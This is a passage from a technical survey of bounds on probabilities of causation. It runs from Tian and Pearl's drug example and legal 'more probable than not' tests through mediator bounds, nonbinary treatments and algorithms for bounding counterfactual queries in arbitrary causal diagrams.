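Without the drug, 1.4 per cent of the whole population would die. Patients who decline the drug and die also make up 1.4 per cent of the population, so everyone who chose the drug would have survived without it. In Tian and Pearl's story, this is because terminally ill patients avoid the drug. The drug therefore killed every taker who died, including Mr A.

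The other two probabilities are low. PNS is between 0.002 and 0.016, and PS is between 0.002 and 0.031. A surviving patient who declined the drug would therefore have had at most a 3.1 per cent chance of dying if she had taken it. Even when a drug poses little danger to most patients, it can be certain that it caused a particular patient's death.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on data that only just pass the compatibility test. The death rate with the drug passes easily, since 0.016 lies between 0.001 and 0.501. The death rate without it must lie between 0.014 and 0.514, and it is exactly 0.014. Changing only that figure has a drastic effect:

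| Trial death rate without the drug | Takers who would die without it, as a share of the population | PN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0135 | −0.0005 | impossible |
| 0.0140 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.0145 | 0.0005 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.0150 | 0.0010 | 0 to 1 |

One more death per thousand in the control group would remove all information about PN, because PN's denominator, the share of people who both took the drug and died, is only one in a thousand. In a control group of 1,000 people, the number of deaths would typically vary by about four from one trial to the next. Tian and Pearl say that they contrived the numbers.

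### Adding assumptions

Monotonicity means that the drug protects nobody, so a₃ and b₃ are 0. All takers who would die without the drug are then doomed, and PN equals its lower bound:

PN = [P(y) − P(Y₀ = 1)] / P(x, y).

PS and PNS also equal their lower bounds, and PNS becomes P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1), which can be estimated from a trial alone. PN and PS still require both experimental and observational data. With observational data alone, monotonicity does not narrow the bounds on any of the three.

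Experimental and observational data together can refute monotonicity. If the drug protects nobody, banning it cannot raise the death rate and giving it to everyone cannot lower it, so P(Y₀ = 1) ≤ P(y) ≤ P(Y₁ = 1). The rates in Mr A's case, 0.014, 0.015 and 0.016, satisfy these inequalities. Proving monotonicity from data is much harder. In *Personalized and Situation-Specific Decision Making*, Mueller (2025) considers a population in which half of the people choose a treatment, and the outcome occurs in half of those who choose it and half of those who don't. Monotonicity may hold whenever the outcome rate in the trial is at least 50 per cent with the treatment and at most 50 per cent without it. The data prove it only if the rates are exactly 75 and 25 per cent, the most extreme values that the compatibility test allows.

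The absence of confounding helps in a different way. If people who choose the drug would respond like everybody else, the death rates among takers and decliners equal the trial rates, and either source will do. The bounds on PN become

max{0, 1 − 1/RR} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, P(y′ | x′) / P(y | x)},

where RR is the relative risk, the death rate among takers divided by the rate among decliners. Robins and Greenland derived these bounds in 1989. The lower one is the excess fraction, so the excess fraction is a floor for PN, and equals it if monotonicity also holds.

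Pearl's 1999 results required that the pair (Y₀, Y₁) be independent of choice, which no data can confirm. Tian and Pearl obtained the same bounds assuming only that each outcome separately is independent of choice. An analyst with both experimental and observational data can check this weaker condition by comparing outcome rates between them. It fails in Mr A's case, because people who chose the drug died at a rate of 0.002, while the trial's drug group died at a rate of 0.016.

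If monotonicity holds but there is confounding, the excess fraction needs a correction:

PN = (1 − 1/RR) + [P(y | x′) − P(Y₀ = 1)] / P(x, y).

For Mr A, the relative risk is 1/14, so the first term is −13. The second term, the correction, is (0.028 − 0.014)/0.001 = 14, and the sum is 1. The correction is large because a difference of 1.4 percentage points in a death rate is divided by 0.001.

The possibilities for PN are:

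| Assumptions | Trial alone | Observational data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | bounds |
| Monotonicity | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | exact, with the correction |
| No confounding | bounds | bounds | bounds |
| Monotonicity and no confounding | 1 − 1/RR | 1 − 1/RR | 1 − 1/RR |

### "More probable than not"

A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct, which means PN > 0.5. A tentative draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law, uses this "but-for" test. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain in *Differential Etiology* that a plaintiff who blames a toxic substance must prove both that it can cause the disease (general causation) and that it caused this particular case (specific causation). PN concerns specific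 causation, but the studies that courts see compare groups.

American courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before inferring that an exposure probably caused a person's illness. Schachtman Law (2011), a lawyer's blog, quotes several rulings. In *Padgett v. United States* (1982), about a nerve disease after vaccination, the court reasoned that a relative risk of 2 or more makes the vaccine the more likely cause. In *Manko v. United States* (1986), the court added that the exposure is not the probable cause when the relative risk is 2 or less.

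Without confounding, the first half of the rule is sound for relative risks above 2, because 1 − 1/RR is then more than 0.5 and PN is at least as high, but the converse does not follow. If 3 per cent of exposed people and 2 per cent of unexposed people fall ill, the relative risk is 1.5 and PN can be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. It equals 1 if the exposure harms 3 per cent of people and protects the 2 per cent who would otherwise have fallen ill. That would be biologically unusual for most poisons, and a court that rules out all protection can put PN at 1/3, but it should recognise that this is an assumption. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, also argues that a relative risk below 2 is on its own a poor guide to whether causation is more likely than not.

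Assuming that the exposure protects no one still does not account for timing. In the radiation example, the relative risk over 20 years is 24/18, or 1.33, so a court that applied the rule would dismiss all 24 claims, even if the radiation had hastened every case. Greenland and Robins give another example, in which an exposure halves everyone's remaining life. If survival times follow an exponential distribution, the death rate doubles and the formula gives 50 per cent, even though the exposure hastened every death.

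The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier killed by a machine-gun bullet ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. If the shell would have killed him anyway and the outcome is "dead by nightfall", PN for the bullet is 0. The Restatement supplements the but-for test in such cases.

When two causes must work together, their PN values can add up to more than 1. In an example from the Restatement, asbestos multiplies a worker's risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking multiplies it by 12, and the two together multiply it by 60. For a worker with both exposures, removing asbestos would reduce the risk from 60 times the normal level to 12 times. If there is no confounding, PN is at least 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 for asbestos and at least 1 − 5/60 ≈ 0.92 for smoking. Both causes can pass the legal test, and courts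 then divide the damages on other grounds.

The Restatement accepts the reasoning behind the doubling rule but calls a fixed threshold "usually inappropriate". The probability for a plaintiff can be higher than the figure for the group if she had a higher dose than the people in the study, or if her doctors have excluded the other known causes of her disease.

Such details can change the bounds considerably. Suppose that an exposure raises the risk of a disease from 10 to 50 per cent in women and lowers it from 50 to 10 per cent in men, with equal numbers of each and no confounding. In the whole population the relative risk is 1 and the lower bound on PN is 0, but for a woman the lower bound is 0.8. An analyst can also compute bounds on PNS within each group and average them. Deja explains that the result is never wider than the bounds without groups. In this example, averaging raises the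 lower bound on PNS from 0 to 0.2. In a breast-cancer study of 192 patients, Kuroki and Cai used this method to reduce the upper bound on PNS from 0.237 to 0.168.

The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark argued that group studies may prove nothing about an individual, because they cannot account for everything specific to the plaintiff. Tian and Pearl reply that if every relevant detail were included, PN would always be 0 or 1. They read the legal standard as requiring courts to use the most specific features for which reliable data exist. That seems reasonable, but it makes PN depend on what researchers happened to record, so the same woman's strong case becomes a weak one if the study did not separate the sexes.

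### Evidence from the steps in between

Investigators often look for evidence along the path from cause to effect, which historians and political scientists call process tracing. A long series of confirmed steps can seem close to proof. In *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022) worked out how much such evidence can add under ideal conditions, where the cause affects the outcome only through a chain of mediators (intermediate variables), no link is confounded, and the investigator knows the exact probabilities at every link.

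In one example, a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. Suppose a child took the medicine and is healthy. Without information about the steps between treatment and health, the probability that the child would not have been healthy without the medicine is between 0.5 and 1.

If every mediator turns out as expected, the medicine caused the child's health only if each link was causal. The links are independent, so their probabilities multiply. If the overall average effect is one third and the chain has five identical links, each link has an average effect of about 0.8, since 0.8⁵ is about one third. In a symmetric process, a variable then follows a positive predecessor with probability 0.9, so the lower bound is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, for one link and 0.89⁵, or about 0.56, for the whole chain. With more links, each link becomes more certain, but the chain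 can break in more places. As links are added, the bound rises only toward the square root of 1/3, or about 0.58.

The lower bound is higher for a chain in which children can get the medicine only by prescription and it works for everyone who takes it. One third of children are healthy without a prescription and two thirds with one, so half of those with a prescription must take the medicine. If a healthy child had a prescription and took the medicine, the prescription certainly caused her to take it, because she could not have obtained it otherwise. The probability that the medicine caused her health is 2/3, because one third of children are healthy without it. The probability that the prescription caused her health is therefore exactly 2/3. Dawid and colleagues prove that no chain can give a higher lower bound with these overall figures.

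Finding that a step is missing is more informative than confirming that it occurred, because a missing step can rule a cause out. If the child had a prescription but never took the medicine, the prescription did not cause her recovery. Confirming a step usually leaves open whether the next one would have happened anyway. In process tracing terms, mediators can provide "hoop" tests, which a true explanation must pass, but not "smoking gun" tests, which would establish it.

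*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) treats partial knowledge of a diagram more generally, as extra constraints on the possible counterfactual distributions. Adding a constraint can narrow the interval or leave it unchanged, but cannot widen it.

### Dawid's objection

All of these results assume that a person has two definite outcomes, one with the cause and one without it. Dawid objected in 2000 that counterfactual conclusions may depend on assumptions nobody can check, and his objection therefore applies to PN. No data can confirm a claim about the joint distribution of the two outcomes, so analysts who agree about every observable fact can still disagree about PN.

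Tian and Pearl answer the charge that it is meaningless to consider the two outcomes jointly. In a structural model, the same background variables determine both outcomes, which gives their joint distribution a clear meaning, although this does not make it testable.

Bounds answer the complaint about testability better, because they do not rely on any particular joint distribution, and their width shows how much the choice of one could matter. In Mr A's case the width is 0, so analysts who accept the data must agree on PN, whatever they believe about the untestable part. Tian and Pearl also point out that the legal question is counterfactual. A statistician who refuses to discuss counterfactuals cannot tell a court whether Mr A would probably have lived.

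The bounds still assume that each person's two outcomes are definite, but chance may play a part even when every fact about a person is fixed. Tian and Pearl allow for this by giving each person a probability of dying without the drug. PN is then the average chance of survival without the drug among people who took it and died. The bounds continue to hold because an analyst can treat the chance events as additional background variables. Dawid himself has since worked with pairs of outcomes, and the 2022 paper on mediators starts by assuming that both outcomes exist and have a joint distribution.

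### Causes and outcomes with many values

A doctor may have three treatments to choose from and care about outcomes other than survival and death. The number of response types grows very quickly as treatments and outcomes are added. With ten of each, the linear program has 100 billion unknowns. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) gave bounds for such cases in eight theorems, but Ang Li and Pearl's recursive formulas, which followed the same approach, often gave bounds that were wider than necessary. In *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, Shu, Wang and Li (2025) replaced these with explicit formulas and proved them valid.

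Their example concerns three treatments for high blood pressure. They ask how many patients would do well on the first, badly on the second and moderately on the third. The data come from a trial with 900 patients and from 900 others who chose their own treatment:

| Treatment | Outcome in question | Share with this outcome in the trial | Patients who chose the treatment | Of these, had this outcome |
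|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 231 of 300 | 200 | 1 |
| 2 | Poor | 270 of 300 | 118 | 45 |
| 3 | Moderate | 223 of 300 | 582 | 483 |

A patient who fits the pattern must have had the predicted outcome on the treatment she chose. Only 1 + 45 + 483 = 529 of the 900 did, so the share of patients who fit the pattern is at most 0.588.

The lower bound starts from the 53.7 per cent of patients who chose treatment 3 and had a moderate outcome. They fit the pattern unless they would have responded differently to one of the other treatments. According to the trial, 23 per cent of people would not do well on treatment 1. Patients who chose treatment 1 and did not do well make up 22.1 per cent, which leaves 0.9 per cent among everybody else. The same subtraction for treatment 2 leaves 1.9 per cent. At least 53.7 − 0.9 − 1.9 = 50.9 per cent of patients therefore fit the pattern, whereas the older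 recursive method gives a lower bound of 42.8 per cent.

Shu and colleagues conclude that more than half of patients respond in this way, but the lower bound is too close to half to support that conclusion. With 300 patients in each arm of the trial, its standard error is about 3 percentage points. As in Mr A's case, the bounds are tight because the experimental and observational data are nearly incompatible. They would have been incompatible if 22 per cent of people in the trial, instead of 23 per cent, had failed to do well on treatment 1.

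The general formula uses the same subtractions. Suppose that a query names k treatments and one target outcome for each. For treatment j, let

- βⱼ be the share of people who chose it and had the target outcome,
- dⱼ be the share who chose another treatment but would have had the target outcome on this one,
- sⱼ be the share who chose another treatment and would not have had it.

The trial and the observational data together determine all three. Let γ be the sum of the βⱼ plus the share of people who chose a treatment that the query does not mention. Then the share of people who would have all k target outcomes is at least the largest of

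0, γ − Σⱼ sⱼ and, for each treatment i, βᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} sⱼ,

and at most the smallest of

γ, each βⱼ + dⱼ and, for each set of m ≥ 2 treatments in the query, the sum of their dⱼ divided by m − 1.

The last term holds because each person chose at most one treatment in the set, so anyone with all the target outcomes counts towards dⱼ for at least m − 1 values of j. With two treatments and two outcomes, the formula reduces to Tian and Pearl's four lower and four upper terms for PNS.

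Shu and colleagues checked numerically that their bounds were sharp for three and four values but could only conjecture it for larger numbers. In October 2026, Shu and Li proved the conjecture in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*. They first showed that the analyst needs to know only which of the k targets a person meets, not her full response type. With ten treatments and a query that mentions all of them, this reduces the number of unknowns from 100 billion to 10,240.

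Shu and Li construct a population that reaches the upper bound. The lower bound is harder, because it requires the groups of people who meet each target to overlap as little as possible, and moving people out of one overlap can create another. They turn this into a network flow problem with limited capacities. A standard theorem then gives the minimum as the largest of 2ᵏ expressions. The compatibility condition, that no sⱼ is negative, leaves only the k + 2 expressions that appear in the formula. A single theorem in the paper also covers queries that include what actually happened, as PN does.

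These bounds use no information beyond the two data sets. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (2026) narrows them by computing the bounds separately for groups with different characteristics and averaging the results. Group size limits this method in practice. In a simulation Deja cites, with 15 yes-or-no characteristics and five million people in each data set, only 529 of the 32,768 possible combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both.

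## Bounds for any causal diagram, from 2018

Tian and Pearl's bounds use data from a trial and ordinary records but almost no information about the causal diagram. Balke and Pearl's program for drug trials uses a diagram in which treatment and outcome share a single background variable. Their method became harder to apply when a second rifleman joined the firing squad, because his response was independent of Bob's and the unknown probabilities had to be multiplied. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers worked out how to state the bounding problem for any diagram whose observed variables have finitely many values. Most work since then has focused on solving it in a reasonable time.

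### Why one table of types is not enough

Suppose a doctor may recommend a drug (Z), and the patient may take it (X) and may recover (Y). The recommendation affects recovery only through the drug. The severity of the illness affects the recommendation and recovery, and the patient's attitude to her health affects whether she takes the drug and whether she recovers. Severity and attitude are independent, and the records contain neither.

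Copying Balke and Pearl's construction would give two types for the recommendation, four for how drug-taking depends on it and four for how recovery depends on the drug. The resulting table has 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 unknown probabilities, and the program is linear. But the table allows populations that the diagram excludes. Suppose 70 per cent of patients with a recommendation take the drug. The diagram implies that 70 per cent of the other patients would also have taken it if the doctor had recommended it, because the recommendation and drug-taking share no unobserved cause. The table allows any dependence between the recommendation and drug-taking types, so this share could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

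Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, use a diagram of this shape to show why the 1994 construction does not carry over. To exclude the extra populations, the analyst must require that the joint probability of each recommendation and compliance type equals the product of their separate probabilities. This constraint is not linear when both factors are unknown. Without it, the bounds can be far too wide, though they still contain the true value because the table covers every population that the diagram allows.

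### How many background states are enough

Severity and attitude may vary continuously, but a computer needs a finite list of values. A theorem that Constantin Carathéodory published in 1911 shows that a finite list is enough. Any weighted average of points in a plane, however many there are, is also a weighted average of at most three of them. Similarly, if a list of d probabilities is a weighted average of many such lists, then d of those lists are enough to produce it.

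In the drug example, each level of severity gives its own list of probabilities for the eight combinations of Z, X and Y. The observed distribution is the average of these lists, so eight suitably weighted levels of severity can reproduce it. The same argument then applies to attitude. In 2018, the physicists Denis Rosset, Nicolas Gisin and Elie Wolfe used Carathéodory's theorem to show that finitely many background states can reproduce the observed distribution in any diagram.

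A model that reproduces the observed data can still incorrectly predict the effects of interventions. The statistician Robin Evans covered interventions in the same year, but only for diagrams without cycles of confounding. In the simplest such cycle, each pair of three observed variables shares its own background variable.

Zhang and colleagues proved that canonical models reproduce every counterfactual distribution in any diagram whose observed variables have finitely many values. One way to see why is to apply the averaging argument to combinations of response types instead of combinations of outcomes. The drug example has 32 combinations of response types, so 32 levels of severity and 32 of attitude are enough.

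The general count uses confounded components. Two observed variables belong to the same confounded component if they share a background variable, or if a chain of shared background variables connects them. Each background variable needs at most as many states as there are ways to choose one function for every observed variable in its component:

number of states = product over the variables V in the component of (values of V)^(combinations of values of V's observed direct causes).

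In a randomised trial with non-compliance, assignment is a component by itself, and treatment and outcome form another. Treatment and outcome each have one binary cause and therefore four possible functions, which gives Balke and Pearl's 4 × 4 = 16 types. In the recommendation example, severity connects Z with Y and attitude connects X with Y, so all three variables are in one component, and there are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 types for each background variable.

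These numbers grow very fast with the number of direct causes. A binary variable with binary causes has the following number of response types:

| Direct causes | Response types |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 |

Severity and attitude need more states when the other variables have more values. If the recommendation, the dose and the outcome each had ten levels, severity and attitude would each need 10²¹ states.

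### The polynomial program

With the states listed, the analyst can write any counterfactual probability as a sum over combinations of states. Each term contains the probability of one level of severity times the probability of one level of attitude. The observed frequencies are sums of the same kind. The bounds are the minimum and maximum of a polynomial subject to polynomial constraints, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the bounds are sharp.

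In their version of the program, both the functions and the probabilities are unknown, so the recommendation example has 64 unknown probabilities and 2,144 yes-or-no unknowns, one for each output of each function. *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller version that assigns each observed variable to one of its background variables. In the example, the recommendation can be assigned to severity, which then needs two states. Drug-taking and recovery are assigned to attitude, which needs 64 states, one for each pairing of the 4 functions from recommendation to drug-taking with the 16 functions from drug-taking and severity to recovery. This version has 66 unknown probabilities and no unknown functions.

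If the confounding forms a cycle, the analyst must also pick one background variable in the cycle, use Carathéodory's theorem to limit its number of states, and then treat it like an observed variable. Duarte and colleagues warn that the number of unknowns can quickly become unmanageable. In that case, the analyst can instead use a single background variable for the whole component, as in the table of 32 types, but the bounds may be too wide.

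The possible values of a query can have gaps in a polynomial program, but not in a linear one, because mixing two populations may make severity and attitude dependent even if they are independent in each population.

No known method solves all such problems quickly. Zaffalon and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard even when the analyst knows the equations, the question concerns the effect of an intervention on a single variable, and the graph is a polytree, which has no loops even if one ignores the direction of the arrows. Ordinary probability calculations on polytrees are usually easy, so the difficulty comes from the unknown background distribution.

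An exact answer may take too long to compute, so it matters whether an unfinished run gives an interval that is too wide or too narrow. If the assumptions and input frequencies are correct, an interval that is too wide still contains the true value, but one that is too narrow may not.

| Method | Diagrams | Interval from an unfinished run |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial program with global search | any | too wide |
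| Formulas from a linear program | a restricted class, for sharp bounds | too wide |
| Posterior sampling | any | too narrow, given plenty of data |
| Credal networks, approximate solver | one background variable per observed variable | too narrow |
| Repeated expectation-maximisation | any | too narrow |

### Global search

Duarte and colleagues' package, autobounds, accepts a diagram, a query, any further assumptions and the available data. In their example, police record a driver's race only when they stop her, while a traffic sensor counts all vehicles. The example assumes that race and being stopped share no unobserved cause, and that police never stop a white driver whom they would have let pass if she had belonged to a minority.

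Let r be the share of drivers who belong to a minority, a the share whom police would stop whatever their race, and m the share whom they would stop only if they belonged to a minority. The average effect of race on being stopped is m. Suppose that police stop 10 per cent of drivers and that 40 per cent of those stopped belong to a minority. Then

a + r × m = 0.10

r × (a + m) = 0.04.

The products appear because a driver's race is independent of her response type. If minority drivers make up 40 per cent of traffic, race makes no difference and m = 0. If they make up only 4 per cent, police must be stopping every one of them, and m is about 0.94. The records alone give an interval from 0 to 0.94. If a survey found that minority drivers make up 30 per cent of traffic, the effect would have a single value, 0.048 (with a = 0.086). The package can include such a figure as another constraint.

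To find the extremes of a polynomial, autobounds uses a method called spatial branch-and-bound:

1. Divide the space of unknowns into regions. In each region, enclose the query between two linear functions, one that is never above it and one that is never below it. The extremes of linear functions are easy to find, and together they give an outer interval that is certain to contain the sharp bounds.
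2. Use an ordinary optimiser to look for models that fit the data and give extreme answers. These answers form an inner interval, which the sharp bounds must contain.
3. Discard every region whose linear limits show that it cannot improve on the answers already found. Divide the remaining regions and repeat.

The outer interval shrinks and the inner one grows until they meet or the user stops the run. The package reports the outer interval and a number ε, which is the outer interval's width divided by the inner interval's width, minus 1. If the outer interval runs from 0.10 to 0.60 and the inner one from 0.15 to 0.55, then ε = 0.5/0.4 − 1 = 0.25. The reported interval is then at most 25 per cent wider than necessary, a guarantee that an ordinary optimiser alone does not provide.

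The method also handles some questions that linear programming cannot, such as the average effect among compliers when there may be defiers. In a simulated trial with defiers, the average effect was −0.25 for everybody and −0.36 for compliers. Using the instrument assumptions, autobounds put the effect for everybody between −0.55 and −0.15, but its bounds for compliers were −1 and 1, the widest possible. When Duarte and colleagues added the false assumption that there were no defiers, the program had no solution, which exposed the mistake. The standard linear estimate of the effect among compliers was −0.74, about twice the true size, with no sign that anything was wrong.

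The search took seconds in these examples. For larger problems, *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) warns that the computation required can grow rapidly with the number of variables and categories, and that optimisation methods may fail to converge.

### Formulas for a class of diagrams

A numerical search must start again with every new data set. *A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (Sachs, Jonzon and colleagues, 2020) instead extends Balke's approach of deriving formulas once and reusing them. Researchers can also use the formulas to compare study designs before they collect data.

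The method divides the observed variables into a left group, which may be empty, and a right group. The bounds are sharp for the queries it covers if the diagram meets four conditions:

- Every arrow between the groups points from left to right.
- No background variable affects both groups.
- All the variables on the left share a background variable.
- All the variables on the right share a background variable.

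A randomised trial with non-compliance qualifies, with assignment on the left and treatment and outcome on the right. It still qualifies if assignment may affect the outcome directly, but the outcome then has two causes and 16 response types, so the right-hand side has 4 × 16 = 64 combinations instead of 16.

The first two conditions ensure that the linear constraints hold in every model of the diagram, and the other two rule out any further constraints. The recommendation example fails the fourth condition because severity and attitude each affect only two of the three variables. Treating them as one background variable makes the program linear again, and the resulting formulas are valid but may not be sharp.

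Sachs and colleagues' package, causaloptim, builds the linear program from the diagram and the query. It then lists the vertices of the program's dual, each of which gives one term in the formula. The query may set one variable to different values along different paths, such as when it concerns the outcome if a patient took a drug but her blood pressure stayed at the level it would have had without the drug.

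Each term is a valid bound by itself, so an incomplete list still gives a valid interval, though it may be wider than necessary. Boushehrian and colleagues prove that the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of outcome values, even for the instrument diagram, so completing the list can be impossible in practice.

### Sampling possible models

Zhang and colleagues avoid solving their polynomial program by drawing models at random from those that fit the data. They begin with a prior distribution over the functions and the state probabilities, then repeat the following steps:

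1. Give each person in the data a background state that is compatible with her record, favouring states that are currently probable.
2. Redraw the state probabilities according to how many people are in each state.
3. Redraw the functions, keeping every output that the records determine and choosing the rest at random.
4. Compute the counterfactual probability in the resulting model by abduction, action and prediction.

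The range of the answers approximates the bounds. With unlimited data and draws, it converges to the sharp bounds for any prior that covers the whole possible range.

Too few draws make the range too narrow, because the sampler may never reach the most extreme models. The range can also be too wide if there is too little data, since the draws then include models whose long-run frequencies differ somewhat from the true ones. Zhang and colleagues take at least 4,000 draws, which by their formula gives a 95 per cent chance that the range covers at least the middle 95 per cent of the posterior distribution. This gives little assurance that the range reaches the sharp bounds, which lie at the edges of that distribution.

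In simulations with known answers, the method returned the single correct value, 0.5085, for a query that the data identified. For a probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) with observational data alone, it matched the sharp interval from 0 to 0.6775. In a diagram where a third variable shares one background variable with the treatment and another with the outcome, it gave bounds of 0.49 to 0.65 for a true value of 0.59. The bounds of Robins and Manski, which ignore the diagram, were 0.22 to 0.83.

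A more realistic test used the International Stroke Trial, which gave patients aspirin, heparin, both or neither. Zhang and colleagues filtered the data to imitate confounding and kept 1,000 observations, with six treatments, an instrument with ten values and a health score from 0 to 3. If everybody received only aspirin, the average score would be 1.34. The sampler gave an interval from 0.44 to 2.32, compared with 0.31 to 2.87 for natural bounds at the 95 per cent confidence level. The sampler's interval is about a quarter narrower but still covers 63 per cent of the scale. Zhang and colleagues do not report the sharp bounds for this case, so it is unclear how much narrower a better method could make the interval.

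When the number of states is very large, the sampler stores only those it has assigned to at least one observation. In a simulation with ten-valued variables, each background variable had 10²¹ possible states, but 1,000 observations could occupy at most 1,000 of them at a time. The resulting interval, 0.49 to 0.85, contained the true value of 0.64.

### Credal networks and repeated runs

Zaffalon and colleagues start from known equations, or from a canonical model if the analyst has only the diagram. When each observed variable has just one background variable, the data restrict each background distribution separately, and the restrictions are linear. The model is then a credal network, a Bayesian network with sets of possible probabilities in place of single numbers. Researchers had been developing algorithms for such networks for decades. The bounds remain hard to compute because answering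 a query can require multiplying probabilities from different sets. Exact calculation was feasible only for models with fewer than ten variables.

For larger models and other diagrams, they use expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data with missing values, which here are the background states. Each run starts from a random background distribution. It computes the probability of each state given each record, averages these probabilities over the records to get a new distribution, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. If the resulting model fits the data as well as any distribution could, the analyst uses it to compute the query. Otherwise, the analyst discards the run.

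The three-state example from their work shows why the starting point matters. V is 0 when U is 0, and 1 when U is 1 or 2. Suppose V is 0 in 40 per cent of the records, and the query is the probability that U is 1. That probability can be anything from 0 to 0.6. A run that starts with equal probabilities for the three states ends at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A run that starts at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 ends at 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15. The data don't determine the ratio of the last two probabilities, so the method leaves it unchanged. After these two runs, the reported interval is 0.3 to 0.45.

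Every accepted run gives a possible answer, so the interval can only be too narrow, and more runs can only widen it. Zaffalon and colleagues use the spread of the answers to estimate how much of the interval is missing. If answers are equally likely to fall anywhere between the true bounds, 50 runs give a probability of about 98 per cent that neither end is off by more than a tenth of the interval's width. If nine runs all give the same answer, the probability that the query is identified is about 98.5 per cent. These figures depend on an assumed distribution of answers, so they are weaker than the guarantee from a global search.

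In a test on 101 synthetic models with 5 to 19 variables, fewer than 200 runs were enough in most cases to bring the typical error in the interval's endpoints below a tenth of its width. But exact bounds were available only for some of the small models. For the rest, the results were compared with those from more than 300 runs of the same method, so the test could not detect an extreme that the method always misses.

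The Asia network, a textbook model of lung disease, allows a comparison with exact bounds. Zaffalon and colleagues generated 5,000 records from it and computed the PNS of several causes for shortness of breath, using 71 runs:

| Cause | Exact bounds | Repeated expectation-maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 0.65 to 0.76 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Lung cancer | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.37 to 0.48 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.36 to 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.46 |
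| Smoking | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.24 to 0.51 |
| Visit to Asia | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

Only the interval for smoking is visibly too narrow. The method also worked for a model of palliative care in which one variable had 65,536 response types, too many for the credal network algorithms. That calculation took about 75 minutes for 160 runs.

### Which diagrams need only a linear program

Sachs and colleagues' four conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a linear program. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for diagrams with at most two background variables in each confounded component, assuming that every combination of observed values has a positive probability.

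The recommendation example turns out to be linear. The constraint that caused the difficulty was

P(recommendation and compliance type) = P(recommendation) × P(compliance type).

Nothing observed affects the recommendation, so its response type is its value. The records show how often doctors recommend the drug, so one factor in the product is known. The analyst can go back to the table of 32 types, add these constraints and get sharp bounds from a linear program.

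In general, if a component has two background variables, one of them must affect every variable in the component that has an observed cause. Here attitude affects both drug-taking and recovery, so this condition holds. It fails if X affects Y, Y affects a third variable D, and X shares one background variable with Y and another with D. The response types of Y and D must then be independent, and the data don't determine the distribution of either, so a product of two unknowns remains.

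Whether a problem meets the criterion also depends on the query. Suppose a diagram contains two separately confounded treatment-outcome pairs. The sum of two counterfactual probabilities, one from each pair, is linear. The probability that both counterfactual outcomes occur is the product of these two unknown probabilities, so it fails the criterion. It is still easy to bound, because the two factors vary independently. The analyst can multiply their lower bounds to get the lower bound, and their upper bounds to get the upper bound.

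Bellot's last condition concerns parts of the diagram that do not affect the query. Leaving them out makes the program smaller, but it can hide the fact that no population consistent with the diagram could produce the data. If everybody in a trial takes the drug, but everybody recovers in one arm and nobody recovers in the other, the instrument assumptions must be false. A program that computes only the share of patients in each arm would still report an answer, because it ignores treatment and outcome. Bellot's package, partialid, uses a linear program when the conditions hold and a polynomial one otherwise.

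### When the diagram is incomplete

All these methods need a complete diagram, which many analysts do not have. *Partial Identification Under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (Rossetto and Antonucci, 2026) starts from only the order of the variables. This order follows from the query, because asking what Y would have been under a different X makes sense only if X comes before Y.

They let every earlier variable affect every later one and add a single background variable that affects them all. This model covers every diagram with the same variable order, and the program is linear because there is only one background variable. They prove that the model's bounds are sharp given the order, that any order compatible with the query gives the same bounds, and that variables outside the query make no difference to the bounds.

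The program can be made very small by merging response types that produce the same record and agree on whether the counterfactual event occurs, much as Shu and Li merge types that meet the same targets. This leaves at most two groups for each possible record. The upper bound is the share of people whose records are compatible with the event, and the lower bound is the share whose records guarantee it. This method gives the bounds of Robins and Manski on the recovery rate if everybody took a drug, and Tian and Pearl's bounds on PNS from observational data alone. A full diagram generally gives narrower bounds because it adds assumptions about which variables are independent.

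*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* covers the case where an analyst knows only part of the diagram. Each measured characteristic that the treatment does not affect, such as age or sex, gives linear constraints on PNS. The program can combine results by age from one study with results by sex from another, even if nobody has data on both together.

Adding a mediator can narrow the bounds further, but it makes the program polynomial again. If a drug works only through blood pressure, and the analyst has measured every common cause, then a patient's recovery at a given blood pressure is independent of whether she took the drug. The program is polynomial because this independence sets one product of unknown probabilities equal to another.

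## Assumptions weaker than a full formula, from 2019

A causal diagram often gives only a wide interval for a counterfactual probability, while a complete set of equations gives a single answer that may depend on a formula nobody has checked. Some assumptions fall between the two and concern how a person's outcome with the treatment relates to that person's outcome without it. A randomised trial does not show how the two outcomes pair up, so an analyst must either assume a pairing or consider every pairing that fits the data. Much of the work since 2019 comes from machine learning, where researchers train neural networks and use them to answer counterfactual questions.

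### Three ways to pair Bob's responses

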